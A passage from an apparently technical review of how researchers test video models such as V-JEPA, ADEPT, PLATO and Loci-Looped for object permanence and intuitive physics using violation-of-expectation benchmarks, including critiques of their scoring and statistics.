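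V-JEPA carries nothing over from one window to the next, so its memory is limited to the time one window covers. At 7.5 frames per second, a window of sixteen frames covers 2.1 seconds. If a screen hides everything for longer than that, the cancellation argument for matched sets applies, and the mean score cannot separate the possible videos from the impossible ones.

A researcher can extend the limit by dropping more frames, but objects then move further between the remaining frames. Garrido and colleagues listed several frame rates and windows of 16 or 32 frames, and their final settings differed between tests. For GRASP, a set of simulated videos covering ten physical properties, V-JEPA received 16 frames at 5 per second, or 3.2 seconds. For InfLevel, it received 32 frames at 6 per second, or 5.3 seconds, which is longer than the three-second clips it was trained on.

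If most of a long window is context, the first prediction may come too late in the video to catch the impossible event. *IntPhys 2* therefore starts with a short context and lets it grow to the chosen maximum, so that the model predicts every frame except the first. This hardly changed the results for the models available. V-JEPA's accuracy on the new videos was 53.0% with the old procedure and 53.8% with the new one.

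Within a window, the context length determines how much video the model receives and how far ahead it has to predict. On IntPhys, a context of two frames gives the model about 0.3 seconds of video and leaves the next 1.9 seconds to predict. Ten frames give it 1.3 seconds and leave 0.8 seconds to predict. Garrido and colleagues found that shorter contexts worked better for most properties. They suggest that predicting far ahead while a ball is in view may be easier for the model than recalling a ball that appeared early in the context and then disappeared.

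Objects that enter the scene raise the error at any context length, because the model cannot predict them. For IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues computed the error at each starting frame with contexts of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 frames and kept the smallest:

e_min(t) = the smallest e(t) over the five values of C

If the ball arrives in the fifth frame of the window, the contexts of two and four frames don't include it, but the longer ones do, so the model can use them to predict what follows. Taking the minimum then discards the high errors. Garrido and colleagues write that this removes the spike, but judging by the formula, it should only shorten the spike, since a ball that arrives in the last six frames of a window is in none of the five contexts. The filter has the same effect when an object appears from nowhere, so it can also remove part of the response to a real violation.

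Finally, the researcher may have to decide where to measure the distance. Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, predicts compressed codes that a decoder turns into pixels, so the distance can be measured between codes or between pixels. *IntPhys 2* reports that Cosmos's accuracy on the original IntPhys videos was at chance with pixels and about 85% with codes. Reporting only the pixel result would have made it seem that the model had learned nothing relevant.

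### Choosing the context on the test items

For GRASP and InfLevel, Garrido and colleagues chose the context length separately for each property, using whichever gave the highest accuracy on the test videos. They present the results as the best performance the model can reach. Su and colleagues did the same on IntPhys 2.

Reporting only the best of several settings inflates accuracy, because some settings do better than others by luck. If a model guesses on 60 pairs, its accuracy has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points around 50%. If a researcher tries five context lengths and the results are independent, the best will average about 57.5%. Trying three frame rates and two window sizes as well makes 30 combinations, and the best will average about 63%. In practice, the settings are tested on the same videos, so their results are correlated and the inflation is smaller. Using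 more pairs also reduces it. With 500 pairs, the best of five averages 52.6%.

Choosing the context length separately for each property inflates accuracy more than choosing one length for all of them, because each property gets whichever length happened to score best on it. With three properties of 60 pairs each, a model that guesses at random would average 57.5% accuracy with separately chosen lengths and about 54% with a single length.

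The inflation matters most for results near chance. *IntPhys 2* reports each model's best run, usually out of about a dozen, on 506 pairs. Random guessing in 12 independent settings would give a best score of about 53.6% on average, and V-JEPA's best was 53.75%. The inflation matters much less for the IntPhys score of 98%, which is too far from chance for this much luck to explain. That score also takes the minimum over contexts using only the model's prediction errors, not information about which videos are impossible.

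Garrido and colleagues also tested a fixed context of two frames for every property and dataset. They point out that infants in these experiments are not told which property is being tested either. Accuracy fell, but V-JEPA stayed above chance, and they describe the effect on it as minor. Results on IntPhys and InfLevel were fairly stable across context lengths. Results on GRASP varied most, even for untrained networks. Changing the context can therefore change the score even when a network has learned nothing, perhaps by changing how biases in the videos affect the error.

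To avoid tuning on the test videos, researchers usually try every setting on a separate calibration set, then run the test videos once with the best one. *IntPhys 2* provides five simple scenes for this. It also has a held-out set of 344 videos (172 pairs), on which each model ran once with the settings that had worked best on the main set. V-JEPA scored 54.65% there, still slightly above chance, but with so few pairs, guessing would often give a score that high.

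A threshold for single videos should also be set on data separate from the test items. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* fits one on 24 separate configurations before applying it to new ones. Garrido and colleagues object that scenes testing the same property are so similar that a calibration set would leak information about the test. That is a reason to calibrate on different kinds of scene, not to choose the threshold on the test items, which leaks more.

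### Surprise as improbability

V-JEPA makes one prediction for each missing part of a video. Other models output a probability distribution over what might come next, and the researcher can then measure surprise by how improbable the observed frame was:

Surprise = −log p(observed frame | earlier frames)

The negative log-likelihood is higher for outcomes to which the model assigned lower probability. *LikePhys* applies a related idea to video generators.

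Sometimes it amounts to a distance. If the model's distribution for each value is normal, with mean ŷ and standard deviation σ, the surprise for an observed value y is:

(y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + log σ + a constant

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues note that with σ fixed at 1, this is equivalent to squared error. The two measures therefore rank videos identically. V-JEPA's score uses the absolute difference, which corresponds in the same way to a distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails, again with a fixed spread.

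Distance-based and probability-based scores differ when the model's uncertainty varies. For a prediction that is wrong by 1 unit, the probability-based score, leaving out the constant, is about 6.6 if the model's uncertainty was low (σ = 0.25) and about 0.8 if it was high (σ = 2). A distance gives both errors the same score, so flickering leaves can count for as much as a vanished toy. A probability-based score can give the leaves less weight if the model has learned how unpredictable they are.

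They also differ when several outcomes are likely, as with the ball that may roll left or right. If a model must give a single position for the ball, the midpoint is its safest choice. A distance-based score then treats both normal outcomes as surprising and assigns zero surprise to a ball in the middle, where it never goes. A distribution with two peaks gives left and right low surprise and the middle very high surprise.

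Some researchers instead measure how much a frame changes the model's distribution over the hidden state of the scene, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the updated distribution from the earlier one. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics* (2022) uses this score. In principle it can disagree with the negative log-likelihood. For example, a burst of random static is an improbable picture, but it need not change what the model infers about the objects. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found only slight differences when they repeated their analysis with this measure. Their videos showed a few plain objects in frames 64 pixels wide, so the two scores may differ more in natural video, where much more of the picture is unpredictable.

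## Testing models that represent separate objects

Riochet and colleagues tested networks that predicted one mask for the whole frame. These networks performed at chance whenever the impossible change happened behind a screen. The first models with consistently good results on hidden changes were object-based, meaning that they describe a scene as a list of separate objects, each with properties such as position and shape.

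Representing objects separately suits the test well. A ball hidden behind a screen has no pixels, so a network that describes the whole picture with a single list of numbers may reduce its error more by using those numbers for the floor and the shadows. An object-based model can keep an entry for the ball while it is out of view. But keeping an entry for a hidden object is already close to object permanence, so the meaning of a high score depends on whether the model learned to find objects and predict their motion or its designers built in these abilities.

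### ADEPT: a supplied physics engine

Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, built a model called ADEPT that combines learned vision with a ready-made physics engine, the kind of program that moves objects in a video game. It processes a video in these steps:

1. A network divides the frame into objects.
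2. A second network estimates each object's size, position, velocity and rotation, using the current frame and two earlier ones. It treats large, thin objects as screens and everything else as an ellipsoid (a stretched or flattened ball).
3. The physics engine moves the objects forward to the next frame, with some random variation.
4. The model compares the result with what the vision networks find in that frame.

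The coarse shapes let ADEPT handle unfamiliar objects, since it represents both a toy truck and a bowling pin as ellipsoids. But this also means it can miss one turning into the other. Smith and colleagues point out that young infants also track new objects while missing changes of shape.

ADEPT uses particle filtering to follow many hypotheses about the scene at once. Each hypothesis has a weight, which rises if its objects' outlines overlap well with those in the new frame. An ordinary physics engine would give almost no probability to an object vanishing, so every hypothesis would be wrong after a violation. To let the model recover, Smith and colleagues have the engine very occasionally add or remove an object or change an object's velocity at random.

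The surprise at each frame is the negative log-likelihood:

Surprise(t) = −log Σ wₘ p(oₜ | hypothesis m)

Here oₜ is the set of objects found in the frame and wₘ is the weight of hypothesis m. The surprise score for a video is the highest value across its frames.

Suppose a model puts 98% of its weight on hypotheses with a cube behind a screen and 2% on hypotheses in which the cube has vanished. Suppose also that a correct hypothesis gives the next frame a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one gives it 0.001. If the screen drops and the cube is there, the total probability of the frame is about 0.88 and the surprise is 0.13. If the floor is empty, the probability is about 0.019 and the surprise is 4.0. The hypotheses without a cube then hold about 95% of the weight, so an empty floor in the next frame causes little further surprise.

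Smith and colleagues trained ADEPT's vision networks on 1,000 videos of objects moving without collisions, and tested the model on 1,512 videos in eight scenarios taken from infant research. Apart from the screens, none of the test objects had appeared in training. The researchers compared ADEPT with the two kinds of mask-predicting network from IntPhys and with an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from frame to frame. The table gives each model's pairwise accuracy.

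| Impossible event | ADEPT | Mask predictor | Adversarial mask predictor | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears behind a screen | 77% | 51% | 63% | 47% |
| Object vanishes behind a screen | 83% | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| Screen rotates through an object and back | 73% | 53% | 84% | 63% |
| Same, ending after the first swing | 79% | 61% | 81% | 52% |
| Object jumps unseen between two screens | 79% | 77% | 76% | 34% |
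| Object crosses the gap in view, but two are found at the end | 80% | 82% | 60% | 53% |
| Object passes behind a screen too quickly | 76% | 29% | 60% | 40% |
| Object ends up beyond a solid wall | 68% | 52% | 44% | 44% |

ADEPT was the only model above chance in every scenario. Its eight scores average 77%, although the paper gives 79% overall. The first row of the paper's table may contain a copying error, because the last two networks' scores and confidence intervals in that row are identical to their overall averages. The adversarial network beat ADEPT on the longer version of the rotating screen, so representing separate objects did not always give better results.

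ADEPT's errors are fairly easy to trace. In one video, the vision network estimated that the screen had rotated only part of the way, which left room for the object underneath, so the model registered no violation. In another, an object appeared on the far side of a wall. ADEPT located it correctly but treated the short distance from its expected position as a measurement error, because the comparison ignored the wall between the two positions.

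Sixty adults then rated how surprising they found the events in a subset of 64 videos, each seeing only one video from any matched pair. ADEPT's accuracy was close to theirs in six of the eight scenarios, all but the appearing object and the wall. Across scenarios, its accuracy typically differed from human accuracy by less than half as much as that of any other network. Because this comparison uses only the average for each scenario, ADEPT's surprise scores may still have differed from the adults' ratings on individual videos.

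Smith and colleagues retrained ADEPT's vision on IntPhys videos of physically possible events but kept the same physics. ADEPT then reached 73% on the IntPhys object permanence videos, compared with 65% for the LSTM.

The engine already contained permanence, continuity and solidity, so none of these scores is evidence that a network can learn those principles. ADEPT learned to turn pictures into objects from labelled examples. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they take object representations as given and treat the reading of images as the main thing to be learned. Their results show that a system with the right principles can often detect a violation even when it represents the scene only roughly.

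### PLATO: learned physics, supplied objects

A network without a physics engine or object codes had already shown some sensitivity to impossible events. In *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology*, Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2018) trained a general-purpose network with a memory on five kinds of event and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence as its surprise score. Across 8,000 pairs of videos of each kind, surprise was higher on average for the impossible videos in all five kinds, though it varied considerably between pairs. When one network learned all five kinds together, the effect disappeared for containment, where an object should move with its container.

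The training events closely resembled the test events. For object permanence, the network trained on planks falling onto cubes, spheres or empty floor, and the test showed a plank falling flat as if the cube beneath it had disappeared. Piloto and colleagues did include possible events that ended like the impossible ones, so an unfamiliar ending could not explain the result. They also added a third pillar to scenes in which a ball rolled behind two. The network trained only on the two-pillar scenes still had higher surprise for the impossible version, but the network trained on all five categories showed no reliable effect. Smith and colleagues considered this kind of training too close to the test and unlike the experience of infants, who do not grow up seeing such experiments.

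*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) separates training from testing more sharply. It introduces the Physical Concepts dataset, which has 300,000 short training videos built from random combinations of events such as rolling, falling, stacking and collisions. None of these videos contain the specific test events. Each video has 15 small frames, and a mask marks every object in each frame.

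The new model, PLATO, uses the masks to cut each frame into separate pictures of up to eight objects. An encoder compresses each picture into an object code of 16 numbers, and a decoder can turn the code back into a picture. PLATO stores all the earlier codes for each object. A recurrent network, with a separate memory for each object, then predicts the next codes. Before each prediction, it calculates how every object may affect every other one, so a ball's next position can depend on the block in its path. The decoder turns the predicted codes into pixels, and the surprise score is the sum of their squared errors over the whole video.

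The test has 5,000 matched sets for each of five concepts. The possible and impossible videos contain the same frames, as in IntPhys, and also the same pairs of neighbouring frames. To check that changes between neighbouring frames did not reveal which videos were impossible, Piloto and colleagues replaced PLATO's predictor with a rule that repeated the current frame.

They also built two "flat" versions of PLATO, which represent the whole scene with one code. In one version the code has 128 numbers, the same total as PLATO's eight object codes. In the other it has 16, which keeps the predictor the same size as PLATO's. The scores below are the share of sets in which the two impossible videos produced more total surprise than the two possible ones, averaged over five training runs.

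| Concept | Impossible events | PLATO | Flat, 128 numbers | Flat, 16 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Ball skips the gap between two pillars, or appears only in the gap | 89.1% | 70.5% | 54.8% |
| Object persistence | Plank falls flat over a cube, or rests on a cube that was not there | 67.8% | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| Solidity | Tall block sinks through a container, or short block fails to sink in | 71.9% | 50.3% | 36.5% |
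| Unchangeableness | Objects differ after a curtain has hidden them | 65.6% | 49.3% | 53.8% |
| Directional inertia | Ball hits a block at an angle and returns the way it came | 72.7% | 69.4% | 45.2% |

PLATO was above chance on all five concepts but got about a third of the object persistence sets wrong. The larger flat model came closest to PLATO on directional inertia, the only concept tested entirely in plain view. Its results there varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 20 percentage points), so some runs may have matched PLATO. On persistence, solidity and unchangeableness, where the critical change is hidden, the larger flat model's average was at chance.

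*Can a computer think like a baby?* (2022), a commentary in the same journal, presents PLATO as outperforming systems that learn from scratch. But the flat models received no information from the masks, so the comparison does not separate the effect of PLATO's format from the effect of its extra information. The masks also list objects in the same order in every frame, so PLATO does not have to work out whether an object that reappears from behind a screen is the one that went behind it.

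In reply, Piloto and colleagues point to the networks in IntPhys, which received masks during training and still failed on hidden changes. But those networks also lacked PLATO's memory and its calculation of how objects affect one another. A better control would give a flat model the same masks and identities as extra input.

PLATO did have to learn how objects move. With an untrained predictor, the same object codes gave an average accuracy of only 50.4%. The averages below come from three training runs at each size:

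| Videos used to train the predictor | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4% |
| 10,000 | 64.4% |
| 50,000 | 75.2% |
| 100,000 | 75.3% |
| 200,000 | 75.6% |
| 300,000 | 72.4% |

Piloto and colleagues present 50,000 videos, about 28 hours, as a surprisingly small amount of visual experience. However, only the predictor was trained on the smaller sets. The encoder had already been trained on frames from all 300,000 videos, so the complete model had been trained on much more than 28 hours of video. Accuracy also stopped improving after 50,000 videos, which suggests that something other than the amount of this kind of data limited it.

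Part of PLATO's memory was also built in. The model stores every earlier code, so information about a hidden object remains available as an input throughout the video. When Piloto and colleagues removed the recurrent memory but kept this store, the model did poorly on the persistence and unchangeableness tests, where objects stay hidden longest. The network therefore also had to learn how to use the stored information.

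Piloto and colleagues then tested PLATO, without retraining, on three of ADEPT's scenarios. These include objects absent from PLATO's training, such as rabbits and bowling pins, and a screen that swings upwards. PLATO scored 96.5% on the longer rotating-screen videos, 79.0% on the shorter ones and 76.5% on the object beyond a wall. This is good evidence that the learned motion was not tied to the shapes in the training videos. But the researchers had to put the masks into a consistent order themselves for two of the three scenarios, and they left out ADEPT's other five because PLATO could not run without such an order. They also cropped and shortened the videos, so the scores are not directly comparable with ADEPT's.

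The 2018 and 2022 results conflict less than they first appear to. Piloto and colleagues mention that the gap between object-based and flat models was considerably smaller in preliminary work, where the training events were closer to the test. They suggest that object codes mainly help a model apply what it has learned to new situations. This is plausible, since a rule about how one object moves can be reused in any arrangement of objects, but they did not test the idea separately.

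### Events that need an explanation

A viewer sometimes learns only at the end of an event that something impossible has happened. Suppose a ball rolls behind a wall and comes out on the other side. This looks normal until someone lifts the wall and reveals a fixed block in the ball's path. To judge the event, the viewer then has to work out what must have happened behind the wall.

*X-VoE* tests this with collision, blocking, permanence and continuity events. Its designers vary when the viewer can see behind the wall. In the blocking events, the settings work like this:

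| Setting | When the block is visible | Ball bounces back | Ball passes through | Ideal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Start and end | possible | impossible | 100% |
| Hypothetical | Never | possible | possible | 50% |
| Explicative | End only | possible | impossible | 100% |

In the hypothetical setting, each outcome has a possible explanation, because there may or may not be a block behind the wall. A model that guesses would also score 50% there, so the explicative setting is needed to tell guessing from understanding. The permanence events have no explicative setting, since lifting the wall at the end adds nothing. This leaves 11 groups of 1,000 pairs.

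The accompanying model, XPL, adds a step to PLATO's design. It uses the visible parts of a video, including later frames, to fill in codes for the hidden objects. Its surprise score then has two parts:

S = S_image + S_dynamics

The first part is the mismatch between the filled-in scene and the actual pictures. The second is the mismatch between that scene and the motion the model has learned to predict. If a ball has passed through a block, no filled-in scene should make both mismatches small.

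All the models did well in the predictive setting, including PhyDNet, a general video predictor with no object codes. Good results there are therefore weak evidence for object codes. In the explicative setting, only XPL was consistently above 50%. PhyDNet scored nearly 50% in the hypothetical setting, which is ideal, but it was also at chance in the explicative setting, so its choices were probably random in both.

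XPL's explicative accuracy on collisions exceeded its hypothetical accuracy by close to 90 percentage points. *X-VoE* treats this gap as a sign of explanatory ability, but the ideal gap is only 50 points. A gap of 90 means that hypothetical accuracy was about 10% or lower, so XPL nearly always gave the higher surprise score to the same one of two possible events. This may be reasonable, because only one of the events requires an unseen second ball. A careful viewer might consider the simpler event more likely, in which case 50% would be the wrong target for hypothetical accuracy.

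XPL received masks and object identities, as PLATO did, along with the distance of each visible point from the camera. Its training videos were built like the test videos but contained no impossible events. The supplied identities caused one of its failures. In the continuity events, a ball passes behind a wall without appearing in the wall's window, like the mouse in the infant study. If the rest of the scene is hidden, a viewer can suppose that there are two identical balls, and infants seem to do so. XPL cannot, because its input identifies the two appearances as one ball.

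### Finding objects without masks

*Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (Traub, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tried to do without the masks. Its model, Loci-Looped, has a fixed number of slots, each able to hold one object's position and appearance. Training the model to predict the next frame teaches it to divide the scene among the slots and keep each object in the same slot.

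At every frame, the model combines what it sees with what it predicted:

New state = α × observed state + (1 − α) × predicted state

The network learns to set α separately for each object. When an object goes behind a screen, α can fall to zero, and the slot then runs on its own predictions. Traub and colleagues call this route the inner loop.

The researchers trained Loci-Looped on ADEPT's 1,000 training videos and tested it on objects passing behind a screen. It tracked 96.6% of objects successfully to the end, with an average position error of 2.6% of the picture's diagonal. A version without the inner loop tracked 7.4%, and SAVi, another model that learns its own object slots, tracked 3.2%. Slots alone were therefore not enough for a network to follow hidden objects.

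In the surprise test, two objects went behind the screen and only one came out. Traub and colleagues measured the prediction error within each slot's area and compared it with the error for videos in which both objects reappeared. The error peaked around frame 30, when the missing object should have emerged, and again around frame 65, when the screen fell and revealed an empty floor. Between the two peaks, the model tended to represent the missing object as staying behind the screen, although no training video had shown an object disappearing for good.

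The second peak is well supported (t = 3.68, p < 0.001). The evidence for the first is much weaker (t = 1.69, one-sided p = 0.047), and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.095. The test included only 11 impossible videos. The analysis also left out slots that had failed to track their objects, so it shows what happens when tracking works, not how often the model would detect a disappearance.

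Loci-Looped learned more for itself than ADEPT or PLATO did, but Traub and colleagues still gave it a picture of the empty background for each scene. With a fixed camera, subtracting this picture from a frame shows where the objects are, and the first stage of training used this subtraction. The model still had to learn which pixels belonged to which object. Traub and colleagues also built in a place for each object's coordinates and a penalty for relying on new observations. In shorter training runs, the model successfully tracked 77.1% of objects with the strongest penalty and none with the weakest. Next-frame prediction alone was therefore not enough to produce object permanence, at least in runs of that length.

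### Whether object codes are necessary

Smith et al. and Piloto et al. both concluded that object representations are important for physical understanding. Their experiments show only that these representations helped when models were small and trained on limited amounts of simulated video. The networks without object representations that failed were trained under the same conditions, so their failure does not show that every such network would fail.

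Garrido and colleagues later showed that a model can score high without being supplied with object codes. V-JEPA, which was trained on natural video without masks or object slots, had near-perfect pairwise accuracy on the IntPhys object permanence videos. ADEPT's 73% on the same benchmark looks modest in comparison, even allowing for differences in scoring. Garrido and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the idea that innate core knowledge has to be built in.

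Models that represent separate objects may still be useful. Nobody has shown that a general video model could match PLATO after training on so few videos, and V-JEPA may have developed something similar to object codes on its own. High accuracy also does not show how a model reached it. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* warns that a general model's prediction error can be higher for the impossible video in parts of the picture unrelated to the violation.

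*Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models* (2026) makes the related point that telling possible from impossible events does not directly measure whether a model keeps track of a hidden object. It instead tries to recover from the model's representations the direction of an object that has gone out of view. With Loci-Looped, a researcher can read a hidden object's estimated position from its slot and compare it with the true position. In a general video model, the same information may be spread over many numbers, so a researcher first has to find out whether it is there.

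Researchers have continued to work on object slots for purposes other than these tests. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several newer models that learn slots without labels and use them to predict how individual objects will move and interact over long stretches of video.

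## Testing general video models trained on natural video

Meta's researchers developed V-JEPA mainly for tasks such as recognising what people are doing in a video. They trained it on ordinary footage of sports, cooking and household jobs, which included none of the test videos. A good score would therefore suggest that a model can learn something about objects from everyday video, without a designer first dividing the scene into objects.

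### Predicting the hidden parts of a clip

A V-JEPA training clip has 16 frames spread over three seconds. The model divides it into patches 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames long, which makes 1,568 patches for a picture 224 pixels across. Garrido and colleagues describe a training step that works like this:

1. Hide large rectangles of the picture, in the same place in every frame. There are eight rectangles covering about 15% of the picture each and two covering about 70% each.
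2. Pass the visible patches through the encoder.
3. Have the predictor, a smaller network, use the result to predict a representation for each hidden patch.
4. Pass the clip through the target encoder and keep its representations of the hidden patches.
5. Measure the average absolute difference between the two sets of representations, and adjust the encoder and predictor to reduce it.
6. Move the target encoder's weights slightly towards the encoder's.

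The last step follows this rule:

New target weights = α × old target weights + (1 − α) × encoder weights

The value of α starts at 0.998 and rises towards 1, so the target encoder closes at most 0.2% of the gap in one step. The rectangles stay in place for the whole clip, so the model cannot fill in a hidden patch by copying the same spot from a neighbouring frame. Training takes 90,000 steps with 3,072 clips each, or about 26 years of video, counting repeats.

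The violation-of-expectation test calculates the model's error the same way as in training, but hides a different part of the clip. When the model receives the first few frames and predicts the rest, this error measures how wrong its prediction was. The researcher doesn't need to train a classifier or give the model labelled examples.

However, the model was not trained on exactly this task. In training it receives some patches from every frame, but in the test it receives none from future frames. *Back to the Features* (Baldassarre, Szafraniec et al., 2025) adds that V-JEPA's predictor was designed to help train the encoder, not to forecast accurately. A poor score could therefore reflect weak forecasting, even if the encoder represents objects well.

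### Scores on three benchmarks

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on the IntPhys development set, GRASP and the filmed part of InfLevel. They compared it with VideoMAEv2, a pixel-predicting model that they describe as only marginally better than an untrained network. The VideoMAEv2 figures below come from *Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same protocol.

| Benchmark | V-JEPA | 95% confidence interval | VideoMAEv2 |
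|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | 98% | 95–99% | 59.4% |
| GRASP | 66% | 64–68% | 61.3% |
| InfLevel | 62% | 60–63% | 54.4% |

These are pairwise accuracies. The difference between the models is very large on IntPhys but only about five points on GRASP.

The InfLevel average combines one good score with two near chance. Baldassarre and colleagues tested a released V-JEPA model on the same benchmark, and it scored 76.7% on object permanence, 51.4% on gravity and 51.6% on solidity. Only the gravity and solidity videos depend on an introductory event.

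### Why untrained networks are a better baseline than 50%

V-JEPA-H, the model that scored 98%, has an encoder with about 600 million weights. To examine each property more closely, Garrido and colleagues used V-JEPA-L, whose encoder is about half that size. They trained it five times on HowTo100M, a collection of tutorial videos, and compared the results with 20 untrained networks. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

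| Benchmark and property | V-JEPA-L | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys, object permanence | 85.7% (7.6) | 51.4% (1.0) |
| IntPhys, continuity | 86.3% (6.2) | 51.2% (1.2) |
| IntPhys, shape constancy | 83.7% (7.8) | 51.7% (1.2) |
| GRASP, object permanence | 70.7% (7.8) | 54.1% (5.9) |
| GRASP, continuity | 65.0% (6.1) | 55.0% (5.0) |
| GRASP, support | 98.1% (3.0) | 58.4% (10.5) |
| GRASP, gravity | 74.9% (2.4) | 55.3% (4.3) |
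| GRASP, inertia | 62.0% (2.4) | 54.3% (4.2) |
| InfLevel, object permanence | 72.1% (2.9) | 52.5% (3.5) |

V-JEPA-L showed no significant gain over the untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel.

An untrained network's prediction error still depends on what the video shows. Suppose every impossible video in a group ends with a ball on the floor and every possible one ends with the ball on a table. A random network that happens to have a higher error for balls on the floor would get the whole group right, and one with the opposite bias would get it all wrong. Garrido and colleagues picked the best context length for each property for the untrained networks too, which pushes their average above 50%.

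This fits the GRASP results fairly well. On support, the untrained networks varied so much that, if their scores are normally distributed, about one in six would reach 69%. A researcher who tested one such network against a chance level of 50% could easily conclude that it understood support. Garrido and colleagues explain that GRASP's designers meant models to judge its videos one at a time, so the paired videos are less carefully matched.

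On IntPhys, by contrast, the untrained networks scored almost exactly at chance, with a standard deviation of about 1 point instead of the 6.5 expected from guessing. This small spread is expected because a network's fixed biases cancel out within each matched set.

Scores on individual groups of GRASP videos show how extreme these biases can be. The benchmark has 16 groups of 128 pairs, according to *Time-JEPA* (2026), a project that retested V-JEPA on it. Baldassarre and colleagues report that the video generator Cosmos got 0% on one of the three object permanence groups and 96.9% on another. Their own model got 0% on collision and 100% on the permanence group where Cosmos got 0%. Guessing would almost never get all 128 pairs wrong, so in these groups the surprise score must be following some consistent difference between the two videos.

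If V-JEPA tends to get pairs in the same group right or wrong together, 2,048 pairs provide much less evidence than 2,048 independent pairs would, and the interval of 64–68% for V-JEPA on GRASP is probably too narrow.

Garrido and colleagues tested 14 combinations of benchmark and property, so a simple correction for multiple comparisons would lower the significance threshold from p = 0.05 to about 0.0036. The permanence results on IntPhys and InfLevel are well below this threshold, but the GRASP results for permanence (p = 0.005) and continuity (p = 0.014) are above it. The evidence for permanence is therefore strong on IntPhys and InfLevel and suggestive on GRASP.

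Garrido and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA may do poorly on solidity and collision because its frame rate is too low to capture precise contact between objects, or because such contact is too rare in the training videos. They also relabelled InfLevel as if every cup had a bottom, so that the model no longer needed to remember the introduction. Accuracy rose significantly for V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2, but it also rose for untrained networks, so the increase is not good evidence that V-JEPA understands solidity. The videos in each relabelled pair were no longer equally difficult, because an object that falls through the cup and bounces on the table is harder to predict than one that stays put.

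### Comparison with human errors

Garrido and colleagues also submitted V-JEPA to the private IntPhys test set and compared it with the adults Riochet and colleagues had recruited. The table gives error rates for judging single videos, using the maximum surprise in each video. Chance is 50%.

| Property | V-JEPA-H: visible / occluded | V-JEPA-L: visible / occluded | Adults: visible / occluded |
|---|---|---|---|
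| Object permanence | 8.0% / 28.1% | 25.5% / 47.8% | 18% / 30% |
| Shape constancy | 11.9% / 29.7% | 29.9% / 47.8% | 22% / 30% |
| Continuity | 7.8% / 43.9% | 26.0% / 49.0% | 28% / 47% |

V-JEPA-H made fewer errors than the adults when the change was visible and about as many when it happened behind a screen. Both the model and the adults did worse on the hidden changes. V-JEPA-L was close to chance on them, so V-JEPA-H's larger encoder seems to help considerably when there is no partner video to compare with.

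The match with human performance depends partly on the scoring rule. When scored by the mean instead of the maximum, V-JEPA-H had an overall error of 38% on permanence and 39% on shape constancy, compared with 24% and 26% for the adults. The adults' performance is also fairly easy to match, since some of them were probably inattentive.

The pairwise results on hidden changes are more impressive. Using the mean, V-JEPA-H got 0.56% of the occluded permanence pairs wrong, while a 2020 model by Riochet and colleagues that used object masks got 19% wrong. By the cancellation argument, V-JEPA-H must have used information from before the screen went up, at least over the two seconds its window covers.

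### Which parts of the training matter

Garrido and colleagues next changed one part of the training at a time and retested the model on IntPhys. The method of hiding patches made little difference. Hiding 90% of patches at random, instead of large rectangles, reduced accuracy by about 5 points, compared with about 20 points on tasks such as recognising actions. They also tried hiding the last quarter of each clip along with the rectangles, which makes training more like the test, but this seemed to work slightly worse than hiding the rectangles alone.

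The source of the videos mattered much more. V-JEPA's original training set combines three collections:

| Collection | Contents | Result when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | About 200,000 clips of simple actions, a few seconds each | Almost at chance |
| Kinetics 710 | About 650,000 clips of activities, 10 seconds each | Above chance |
| HowTo100M | About 1.2 million tutorial videos, 6½ minutes each | Best of the three |

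The first result seems odd because Something-Something v2 includes clips of people uncovering objects, which should help a model learn object permanence. However, Baldassarre and colleagues obtained 79.3% on IntPhys after training a predictor on the same collection. Their model, DINO-world, uses the DINOv2 encoder, which had already been trained on a large number of still images. This suggests that the clips contain enough information about motion to train a predictor, but not enough variety to train an encoder from scratch. This explanation is tentative because the two models also differ in other ways, including the size of the predictor.

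HowTo100M contains about 15 years of video, compared with three months for the other two datasets combined, so its size alone might explain why training on it gave the best results. Garrido and colleagues tested this by training on smaller random samples of it. With 0.1% of the videos, or 128 hours, V-JEPA still scored over 70% on every IntPhys property. They kept the total amount of training at about 30 years of video, so the model must have gone through those 128 hours roughly 2,000 times. This suggests that a small variety of scenes can be enough, though not that a model can learn this much from watching 128 hours of video once.

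The model still did well when trained on only a short section from the middle of every video, with 2% of the footage (2,579 hours), but this worked less well than keeping whole videos. Garrido and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the variety of motion within a scene matters, as well as the number of scenes.

They suggested training next on video from an infant's point of view. Su and colleagues have since done this with SAYCam, a collection of recordings from cameras worn by young children. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* describes the resulting model's performance on IntPhys 2 as limited.

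Larger encoders tended to score higher, but the smallest V-JEPA model, with 115 million weights, still exceeded 85%. When Baldassarre and colleagues enlarged only DINO-world's predictor, the model's IntPhys accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.1% and then 90.6%.

### Is predicting representations the key?

Since V-JEPA did well under every method of hiding patches, Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting in an abstract representation space is the key aspect. But their main evidence is the comparison with VideoMAEv2, and they acknowledge that the two models also had different training data. Later results make the conclusion less certain. *IntPhys 2* includes these scores on the original IntPhys videos:

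| Model | What it predicts | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.40% |
| Cosmos-4B | Codes from an autoencoder | 85.42% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Its own representations | 87.22% |
| V-JEPA | Its own representations | 98.30% |

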